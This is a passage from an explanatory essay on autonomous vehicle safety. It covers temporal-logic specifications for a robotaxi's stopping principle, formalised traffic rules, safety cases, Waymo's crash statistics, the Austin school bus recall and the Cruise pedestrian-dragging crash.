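The interval now starts at 0.1 seconds, which is one step later in a trace with ten steps per second. If it started at zero, the fault that set the deadline would also cancel it, and every vehicle would comply. The repair has a cost as well, because a loose cable that causes a new fault every two minutes could postpone the stop indefinitely. Another line limits the delay:

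G(fault → F[0,300] stopped)

The last case begins after a successful stop. The robotaxi is standing in an approved lay-by, and ten minutes later an ambulance needs to get through the gate behind it. Every line is still true, because none of them mentions anyone who needs the space. Adding "not blocking anyone" to the definition of an approved area wouldn't help, because the vehicle was in nobody's way when it stopped. The duty has to continue after the stop:

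G((blocking ∧ movable) → F[0,30] ¬blocking)

G((blocking ∧ ¬movable) → F[0,10] called)

At 6 km/h, the EU regulation's limit, a vehicle can travel 50 metres in thirty seconds. "Called" is true once the vehicle has alerted a human, so a vehicle that cannot move complies by doing so, even if the ambulance remains stuck.

These lines are compatible only because the first one is lax. F requires only that the vehicle be stopped at some moment, so it could park for a tenth of a second and drive away. A more careful rule would require it to stay parked until someone has repaired it. But then the vehicle could not make way for the ambulance without breaking that rule, and someone would have to rank the two rules, as in a rulebook.

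The eleven-word principle is now six lines long, with six time limits and eight true-or-false terms, and it still doesn't cover cyclists. Each time limit is a policy decision, and terms such as "reachable" and "blocking" need long definitions of their own. The effort is worthwhile, though, because each failed version raised a question that somebody would otherwise have had to answer after an incident. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider this one of the two main uses of formal methods, alongside proofs. Writing requirements in logic early in a project can reveal conflicts between them before anyone builds the system.

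### Measuring the margin

A true-or-false answer treats a vehicle that stops one centimetre inside the approved area the same as one that stops in the middle. Signal temporal logic works with measured quantities, such as speeds and distances, and can also give each formula a margin of satisfaction. The margin is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false, and its size shows how strongly the formula is satisfied or violated.

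For a condition such as "the distance is at least 2 metres", the margin is the distance minus 2 metres. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the smallest margin over the whole period, and F takes the largest.

Suppose a robotaxi 4.5 metres long pulls into a 13-metre refuge slot and counts as stopped once its speed falls to 0.1 m/s or less. Its position margin is the distance from its front bumper to the far end of the slot or from its rear bumper to the near end, whichever is smaller.

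| Seconds after the fault | Front bumper past the start of the slot | Speed | Position margin | Speed margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 0 m | 6 m/s | −4.5 | −5.9 | −5.9 |
| 118 | 9 m | 3 m/s | 4 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| 120 | 12 m | 0 m/s | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

F takes the largest value in the last column, so the margin is 0.1 and the vehicle complies. At 118 seconds the vehicle was better placed in the slot but still moving.

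The robotaxi had a metre to spare, but the overall margin is only 0.1 because a stationary vehicle cannot score more than that for speed. The calculation compares metres with metres per second, which makes sense only if a designer decides how many metres count as much as one metre per second. If the designer measures position in units of 1 metre and speed in units of 0.1 m/s, both margins are 1. For a rule that must always hold, the margin also reflects only the worst moment, so a drive with one near miss can score the same as a drive with ten.

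Even so, a planner can search for the path with the largest margin, and a test program can search for the traffic situation that makes the margin smallest. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses formulas in this language to produce dangerous scenarios for testing.

### Traffic codes in logic

Researchers have also formalised parts of real traffic codes. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the work into two tasks. "Codification" turns a legal sentence into a formula but leaves terms such as "overtaking" undefined. "Concretisation" then defines those terms using positions, speeds and accelerations.

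The researchers did both for three sentences of the paragraph on overtaking in German traffic law. A driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone behind, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. German courts accept that a driver behind may have to slow down, as long as this is safe, so the first formula requires only a safe distance from vehicles in the fast lane. The researchers defined overtaking by four moments: the car first touches the lane divider, enters the next lane completely, touches the divider again, and is fully back in its original lane. They also used a proof-checking program to prove that their test for a safe distance is correct under its assumptions.

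In a simulated test, a car travelling at 16.7 m/s overtook one travelling at 11.1 m/s. The faster car satisfied the formulas on endangering and obstructing others but not the one on returning to the right lane, which required it to merge if, and only if, it had enough room. When Rizaldi and colleagues kept only the "only if" part, the same drive passed. But a car that stayed in the fast lane forever would also pass, so the weaker formula no longer requires the car to return "as soon as possible". The researchers suggest that a logic with time limits could help, since it could give the car a few seconds to merge once there is room.

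*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, presents nine rules for German motorways. They combined the traffic code with an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and wrote a plain-language version of each rule so that lawyers could check it. Their following-distance rule gives a car three seconds to restore its gap after another car cuts in, a grace period much like the one above.

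Both projects cover a small part of the law. The nine motorway rules draw on eight sections of the German code, and Rizaldi and colleagues formalised only part of one section. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) is also limited, covering only rules for dual carriageways.

Maierhofer and colleagues then checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles against eight of their rules. They left out the ninth, which concerns vehicles joining from a ramp, because the recordings contained no ramps.

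| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not pass on the right | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| No stopping; no U-turns or reversing; form an emergency lane | 100% each |
| All eight rules | 36.56% |

Nearly two-thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule, although each recording lasted only several seconds. The required distance was short. With the study's values, a car travelling at 30 m/s behind another at the same speed must leave about 11 metres, whereas the two-second rule would require 60. The perfect scores mean little, because none of the recordings included a vehicle stopping or turning round, or a traffic jam that called for an emergency lane.

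These results could mean that drivers often break the law or that the formulas are stricter than the law. For the safe distance, the first explanation is more likely, since 11 metres is far too close at motorway speed. For the speed rule, it is less clear which explanation is right, because the formula has no tolerance and counts a lorry travelling at 81 km/h as a violation. Either way, a vehicle that followed every formula would drive differently from most of the traffic around it.

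One of the nine rules conflicts with the stopping principle. It forbids a vehicle from standing still on the carriageway, a ramp or the hard shoulder unless it is in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle, with no exception for a fault. A robotaxi that pulled onto the hard shoulder with a failed camera could comply with the German act on autonomous driving and still break this formula. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formalised rules in parallel to find conflicts between them.

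Junctions are harder to formalise than motorways. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite German accident statistics for 2019 in which mistakes in turning, moving off or giving way caused 36.5% of car accidents, compared with 26.9% for short gaps and unsuitable speeds. Their formulas for junctions leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trains and signals from police officers, and assume that nothing blocks the vehicle's view. The formulas are of little use for "avoid harming people" because they exclude the people a car is most likely to injure badly.

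### Translation by language models

Formalising a few rules takes a team of engineers and lawyers a long time, so researchers have tried to speed up the work with large language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic. With GPT-4 and a prompt that made the model reason step by step, its translations were correct 72.91% of the time.

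*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model had to translate them into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One rule was that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane to overtake. A literal translation would miss some facts that any driver knows, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.

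The researchers therefore made the model work in four stages. It identified who must do what and under which conditions, described the scene in ordinary language, turned the description into logical terms, and wrote the final code with an explanation. This produced 15 correct translations out of 20. The model got 12 right when it translated the rules directly with 19 worked examples, and 11 when the researchers first rewrote the rules in simplified English. With so few rules, the advantage of the four stages is uncertain, but all three methods made too many mistakes for unsupervised use. Censi and colleagues estimate roughly 200 rules for a full traffic code, and at the four-stage method's error rate, about 50 of them would be wrong.

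These are old models, and newer ones may do better. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) continues this work by deriving driving requirements for particular scenarios from traffic laws. Finding the remaining errors is the harder problem. A wrong formula can run without an error message, and the model may invent new terms when no existing term fits, which Zin and colleagues leave to future work. A language model can save a lawyer time by producing a first draft, but someone still has to compare every formula with the law.

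### Why traffic law resists translation

Harper and colleagues, who worked on Britain's Highway Code, explain that driving rules are often vague, may conflict, and require common sense and knowledge of the context. They cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who discusses some of these difficulties but still argues that traffic rules need to be formalised.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues attribute the vagueness of traffic law to the need for courts to decide cases with little evidence. A judge can rarely establish that a driver was exactly 11 metres behind another car. Driverless vehicles record such distances, so they can follow more precise rules. This is a good argument for replacing "safe distance" with a formula, but a weaker one for replacing a word such as "endanger", which also lets courts deal with cases that lawmakers never listed.

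A rule may also depend on what a driver means to do. Harper and colleagues describe one check that a vehicle leaving a motorway has been indicating for the previous five seconds, and another that a vehicle indicating to leave does so. A vehicle that indicates but passes the exit may have signalled by mistake, or it may have abandoned the exit because a lorry was in the way. Its movements could look the same in both cases, so Harper and colleagues conclude that a checking program may need to monitor the vehicle's intentions as well.

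### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose organising an autonomous system into three layers so that its reasons are easier to inspect. They illustrate the layers with examples from aviation.

| Layer | What it does | In an aircraft | In a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot | Holding a deceleration of 4 m/s² |
| Rules | Follows explicit descriptions of the required behaviour | Rules of the air | Parking in an approved area within 150 seconds of a fault |
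| Principles | Weighs general aims, often with priorities, when the rules do not fit | Airmanship | Deciding whether to move a faulty vehicle for an ambulance |

The rules layer handles normal operation, and the principles layer takes over in unusual situations, where the system may have to consider breaking a rule. Fisher and colleagues describe a drone that is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by crossing a virtual boundary it is supposed to respect. Its human operator should tell air traffic control and cross the boundary. For software, Fisher and colleagues suggest checking that it gives safety a higher priority than the boundary. This check is possible only if those priorities are explicit in the program.

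The division also explains what happened to the stopping principle. Before anyone thought of the ambulance, the principles layer would have had to deal with it. Once someone wrote the line about blocking, the case moved to the rules layer, where engineers can check it. However, the framework does not provide the principles or determine when a rule no longer fits. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that even clear written rules are difficult to formalise, and that formalising general recommendations is "currently out of reach".

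### Checking choices instead of outcomes

The six lines of the stopping formula describe what happens in the world, so proving them in advance would require a model of the road, the brakes and everyone nearby. Fisher and colleagues build on earlier work by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, who proposed verifying what a system chooses given its beliefs. A belief is information the program stores and acts on, such as "the front camera has failed". This approach requires the part of the software that makes high-level decisions to be a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions.

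The first line of the stopping formula could then become:

G((B fault ∧ B reachable) → I refuge)

B stands for "the system believes that" and I for "the system intends to go to". The formula is true if the robotaxi decides to drive to the refuge whenever it believes that a fault has occurred and that the refuge is reachable, even if a lorry hits it on the way.

This is much easier to prove because eight true-or-false terms allow only 256 combinations of beliefs at any moment, and a computer can check the decision for each one. The positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic have no such limit. The approach also fits the way people judge drivers. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in its memory with one that speeds because it calculates that this is the only way to avoid an accident. An investigator couldn't tell the two apart from a recording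 of the speed alone, but could by reading the car's beliefs and intentions. A better map would fix the first problem, but the second requires a ruling on whether such a choice is acceptable. Fisher and colleagues note that German law did not allow speeding even to save a life.

The proof does not show that the agent's beliefs are true. If the perception software labels a crouching child as a bag, the agent may make the decision its designers wanted and still hit the child. The robotaxi may also believe the refuge is reachable when its brakes are too weak to stop there. Engineers need other evidence, such as road tests and statistics, to show how often the beliefs are true. The method also requires a separate decision-making component, so it does not apply to an end-to-end neural network unless designers add one.

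Correct decisions can also fail when the vehicle carries them out. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle in which a planner chose the path, a safety system braked if the vehicle strayed from that path and came too close to an obstacle, and a controller limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed. Each function was sensible by itself, but together they failed when the vehicle had to make a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier. The steering limit prevented the vehicle from following the path, so it headed towards the barrier. The safety system then braked, which tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of the junction. The cause was a combination of parameters that a check of the planner's choices alone would have missed.

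## Showing that a vehicle keeps to the principles

Engineers have to run the whole vehicle in a simulator, on a test track or on the road to catch a problem like the one that could leave that car stopping and starting in a junction.

### Proofs, simulators, tracks and roads

Each kind of evidence can reveal something different. For the robotaxi with the failed camera, they compare as follows.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
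|---|---|---|
| Proof | The planner always heads for a refuge that it believes is reachable | Whether that belief is true |
| Simulation | How often the vehicle arrives safely, over millions of combinations of traffic and weather | Errors in the simulated sensors, brakes and drivers |
| Track tests | The real vehicle notices an unplugged camera and stops where it should | Roads and traffic that the track cannot reproduce |
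| Road miles before approval | How the vehicle copes with ordinary traffic | Faults too rare to occur during the trial |
| Monitoring after approval | How often real faults occur and where the vehicles stop | Problems that nobody records or reports |

The UN rules require simulation, track tests and road tests, partly so that engineers can check the results of one against another. If a simulated car stops from 100 km/h in 96 metres but the real car needs 104, the simulated braking is too strong, and engineers must correct it before they trust other simulated stops.

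Engineers can also test the stopping principle by causing faults on purpose. If they disconnect a camera 3,000 times and the vehicle detects the fault every time, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one such fault in 1,000. If cameras failed on their own once in 500,000 miles, collecting 3,000 failures on the road would take 1.5 billion miles of driving.

### Why miles are slow

Testers may not deliberately injure people, so direct evidence about harm has to come from driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take, using as their benchmark the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

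Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly that dangerous. The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. A tester wants n to be so large that this fleet would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln R ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In a country with half the American death rate, they would need 25 years to show that their rate is no higher than that country's.

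A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Fleets that are safer than human drivers can easily fail the original test. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one five times as safe would have only a 55% chance.

Researchers would need even more driving to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. They would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet's death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, they would need over 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles.

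The calculation behind these figures treats both the system and the way people use it as constant, a point Jones (2025) quotes from Lorenzo Strigini in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Driverless cars receive new software and move into new cities, so some of the miles always come from older software or different driving conditions. The benchmark also changes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024.

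Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show by test-driving alone that their vehicles are safe enough to release. Commercial fleets are now much larger than the hypothetical fleet of 100 cars they considered, but those fleets collect their miles after release, when the public is already exposed to the risk.

### Why Britain set no numerical target

A regulator could still turn the benchmark into a target. Respondents to Britain's consultations suggested requiring vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest few per cent of those drivers. The Department for Transport rejected both ideas in its 2026 draft.

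Its main reason was the lack of data. Britain has no large driverless fleet, and the department doesn't expect the planned trials to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A pilot of 50 vehicles driving 50,000 miles each would cover 2.5 million miles. At the American rate, human drivers would cause about two reported injuries over that distance, so a pilot with no injuries would show very little about safety.

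The department also did not see a good benchmark. Safety varies between types of road, local figures are limited, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, which makes comparisons between areas unreliable. A target set too high might keep useful vehicles off the road. Collision figures also become available only after a vehicle is authorised.

These are good reasons not to use a number at authorisation, but they are weaker for the annual review of the fleet, when those figures will exist. The department will eventually have to compare the fleet's collisions with something, so it may only have postponed choosing a benchmark.

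### A safety case for stopping after a fault

The UN rules also avoid numerical thresholds. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer has to show in a safety case that its system meets these requirements and is free of unreasonable risk.

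A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, evidence is something an assessor can inspect, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the stopping principle, the main claim might be "After any single fault on our list, the vehicle stops without unreasonable risk." The argument is that a safe stop requires four things, and each becomes a smaller claim. The details below are invented.

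| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Where an assessor might attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle notices the fault within half a second | Engineers caused every fault on the list many times | 3,000 induced faults, none missed | The list omits a lens that slowly blurs |
| It can still see, steer and brake | The backup parts share no power supply or software with the main ones | Circuit diagrams, and tests with each part disconnected | Heavy rain affects both cameras |
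| It chooses the least risky place it can reach | The program ranks the places correctly for every combination of beliefs | A proof, and a map of refuges | The map is out of date |
| It gets there without causing a collision | Simulation covers the traffic, and track tests confirm the simulated braking | A million simulated stops and 200 real ones | Real drivers react less predictably than simulated ones |

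The layout makes gaps easier to find. An assessor who thinks of the blurred lens can ask for a test of it. From a report that the vehicle had driven ten million miles safely, the assessor could not tell that anyone had overlooked the problem.

The main claim can also be weaker than each of the four beneath it. If each one fails at most once in 1,000 faults, the whole stop could fail up to four times in 1,000. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and has one fault every 100,000 miles would then have 50 faults a week and up to one failed stop every five weeks. The authority still has to decide whether that is an unreasonable risk.

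The company that wants to sell the vehicle also writes the safety case, so it has a reason to present its evidence favourably. Under the UN rules, authorities can demand audits, demonstrations or extra tests. Manufacturers must also update their hazard analysis with what they learn from monitoring. If the fleet's records showed that one fault in 100 went unnoticed, the first claim in the table would be false, and the company would have to correct both the vehicle and the safety case.

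Authorities do not yet have final guidance on judging these documents. The UN forum may adopt its guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest published body of road evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Some of the counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

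| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With an injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With an injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that American operators must send to NHTSA, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police records. Waymo's researchers leave out motorways and give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. The weighting matters because Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's cars entered districts with more crashes when the company moved from its early test areas to a commercial service across San Francisco.

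The researchers also correct for the injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police, which they put at 32% based on an estimate from national data. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The researchers make no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those results probably don't exaggerate Waymo's advantage in this way.

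Waymo employees designed most of this research. They published the method and an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore don't explain most of Waymo's lead. But Waymo supplied the data for that study too, and federal crash reports don't include mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate unless the company publishes its miles. At the end of 2025, Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, knew of only one company that had released enough data for a rigorous comparison. The results therefore apply to Waymo and not to driverless vehicles in general.

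The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and it includes no cities with much snow. Cars without passengers have fewer people on board to injure, but this cannot explain the similar fall in crashes in which an airbag deployed.

More importantly for the stopping principle, the comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle. It includes a crash in which another car runs into a Waymo vehicle stopped in a live lane, but not the harm caused when two other cars collide while swerving around it or when it delays an ambulance.

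### What the record cannot yet say about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for 2024, human drivers would have been involved in crashes causing roughly three deaths over 271.3 million miles. This is only a rough guide, since the national rate includes motorways and country roads. With so few deaths expected, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in six chance of having at most one death.

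Waymo's distance is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their test also requires a record with no deaths and a benchmark that suits the roads where the cars drive.

The fall in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars are also involved in fewer fatal crashes, because many of the same things cause both. This is still an inference, since a rare software error at high speed could kill several people without having caused any minor injuries beforehand. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that humans cause, but it cannot reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

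### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly drove past buses that were signalling this way. The city's school district counted about 20 cases, and said that in one of them a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

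NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a similar case in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district reported further violations, and in December the company formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles to change their software again. No injuries were reported in the Austin cases.

For that reason, none of them affects the injury figures. By Waymo's count, its cars in Austin had about 11 crashes with injuries over 21 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 68. By that count, the cars were much safer than average, even though they kept breaking a basic traffic rule.

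The violations also show that other monitoring can catch problems that crash statistics miss. British respondents had warned that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations, and here a whole fleet made the same mistake. The school district found it by reviewing individual incidents, long before enough children could have been hurt to change an injury rate. The safety case for such a fleet should include a claim that the vehicle stops for school buses, and twenty violations are enough to refute that claim.

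### Whether a better average is enough

Philip Koopman, the engineer who examined the RSS formula, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that lower average risk does not make a vehicle safe. A fleet can reduce total injuries while shifting some risk onto people who were safer before, such as children getting off a bus. It can also drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver. A driver who passes a school bus cannot defend herself in court by pointing to twenty years without a crash, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a company on those grounds.

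The opposing argument is that a stricter standard could lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, compared introducing automated vehicles when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are much safer. In the long term, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions the study explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and nobody proposes banning all human drivers for it. On this view, a regulator who kept Waymo out of Austin because of 20 violations that injured no one would have accepted dozens of additional injuries to prevent a much smaller risk.

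The study supports only limited conclusions because it depends on assumptions about how quickly the technology improves and whether the public continues to accept it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a crash by an immature vehicle could provoke enough anger to stop the industry.

The reply is convincing on whether to allow the fleet, but Koopman and Widen's argument also concerns what the company owes people once the fleet is running. Waymo could change the software and keep driving, so it did not have to choose between its good average and the children's safety. According to Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about 2.7 injury crashes for every million miles they drive in Austin. Even if the company had kept them off the road while buses were loading, and given up half a million miles while it fixed the problem, only one or two more injury crashes would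 have been expected, assuming that human drivers covered those miles instead.

Whether a vehicle keeps to the principle also depends on who is supposed to follow it. A large fall in injuries largely satisfies "avoid harming people" if that is a regulator's test of whether driverless vehicles benefit the public. But if it is a duty to each person on the road, a lower average injury rate cannot satisfy it, because a pupil in Austin gains nothing from a crash that Waymo avoided in Phoenix. Official texts use both senses. Britain's draft asks for safer roads overall and no disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

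Waymo says that it uses its safety case to judge beforehand whether its cars are safe enough, and that it treats its crash statistics as a later check, not as proof.

### Models of a careful driver

A low average crash rate also doesn't show whether the vehicle drives as well as a careful and competent person, the standard in British law and the UN regulation. Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile is about one-sixth of the benchmark average, low enough that it would still be below the human rate if many of these drivers were excluded. But nobody can measure the crash rate of careful drivers directly, because there are no records of how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

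Researchers therefore use models of a careful driver in particular situations. Waymo tests how well its cars avoid collisions by comparing its software with its own model, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Few people drive like that all the time, so it is a demanding standard for reactions.

The UN's older regulation on automated lane keeping contains a simpler model of a motorway driver. The model driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and can brake at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Engineers can use such a model as a pass mark by running the same scene once with the model driver and once with the automated vehicle. If another car cuts in and the model driver would avoid a collision, the automated vehicle has to avoid it too.

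This gives a clear answer for each scene, but like any test of reactions, it doesn't account for drivers who slow down early. A braking model also doesn't test whether a driver knows the law on school buses.

Behaviour-based models, such as the adapted British driving test and the Dutch benchmark of a would-be examiner, cover more of this. An examiner can fail a car for passing a school bus even if the road was empty. However, two examiners may disagree about what counts as anticipating a hazard, and a test drive includes only a few situations.

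The two kinds of model would work well together, with the first used to test emergencies and the second ordinary driving. Draft UN guidance does not rank them and allows manufacturers to use either or both, as long as they explain their choice. A company could therefore choose the model that is easiest for its vehicle to match, unless the approval authority objects. The UN working group has put the assessment of careful drivers on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

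## Situations that the authors of the principles did not foresee

Each test in a safety case covers a situation that somebody anticipated. In two events in San Francisco, robotaxis took precautions in situations that their companies had not prepared for. In October 2023 a robotaxi ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to get out of the traffic. In December 2025 a power cut darkened many of the city's traffic lights, and robotaxis stopped in the street to wait for advice from remote staff.

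### The Cruise crash

The fullest account comes from Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, which published an investigation it had commissioned and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines and draws safety lessons that the investigators had left out of their scope.

At 9:29 p.m., a Cruise vehicle with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise vehicle's lane but paused in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise vehicle. The Nissan's driver fled.

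The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise vehicle hit her.

| Time | Event | What the software believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | She starts across the Cruise vehicle's lane | Predicted that she would be clear in time, and kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on course to meet | Predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but checked only for conflicts with its own path |
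| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Expected neither of them to enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Tracked her only intermittently, and did not brake |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | Detected something in the way, and began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h | Registered a collision with the side of the vehicle |
| 1.78 | The vehicle stops with her underneath | Concluded that this was not an acceptable stopping place |
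| 1.83 | The vehicle moves off | Began to pull over |
| 5.8 | Her body has made a wheel slip | Inferred a malfunction from the wheel speeds, and began to stop |
| 8.8 | The vehicle stops for good, 6 metres further on | Was still not tracking a pedestrian |

Exponent found no sign that any hardware or software had malfunctioned before the crash. In the terms used earlier, the cause was a limitation, not a fault. Cruise had programmed an emergency stop for the most serious collisions and a pullover for less serious ones, and the software used the point of impact to tell them apart. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected little more than the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the vehicle instead of in front of it and selected the pullover.

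The vehicle moved partly because of a second error, a mislabelled lane edge in its map. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end. If the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane, the vehicle would probably have stayed where it was.

### How one principle defeated the other

Pulling over after a collision applies the stopping principle to a crash instead of a fault. The maneuver is meant to prevent harm, because a vehicle stopped in a live lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. In the Cruise case it caused serious harm, although nobody at the company had ranked a clear lane above a person's life.

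The software could account for harm only to people it was tracking, and it had lost track of the woman. It therefore detected no danger to anyone in moving, and no conflict between the two principles. It would have made the same manoeuvre even if human safety had been given strict priority over everything else. The designers needed a rule that a person who disappears from the sensors next to the vehicle must be treated as still there. Koopman proposes that after a collision a vehicle should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it.

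The stopping principle also ended the dragging. The software treated the vehicle as damaged because a wheel was slipping, and Cruise's vehicles were designed to stop when damaged. Otherwise the pullover might have continued for up to 30 metres. Even this stop took three seconds. Cruise ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability the vehicle had left, and used that ranking to determine how quickly it stopped. The ranking did not account for a person under the vehicle.

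Engineers disagree about whether the vehicle could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would have prevented contact, but that a human driver would probably have responded too late. Koopman replies that fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of automated vehicles, and that this one had earlier warnings. It had detected her stopping in a traffic lane. It had also accelerated towards her while she was on the crossing, although California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care in that situation.

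Cruise employees called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. No engineer could be expected to list the whole sequence in advance, but a pedestrian ending up under the vehicle that hit her is an ordinary result of a collision, and the designers could have prepared for that without foreseeing the Nissan's involvement. According to NHTSA, Cruise's recall the following month covered 950 vehicles that might pull over after hitting someone low on the ground when they should have stayed still.

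### The power cut

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights. Its vehicles treat them as a four-way stop, an American type of junction where everyone stops and then takes turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a vehicle may also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and vehicles waited in the street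 for a response.

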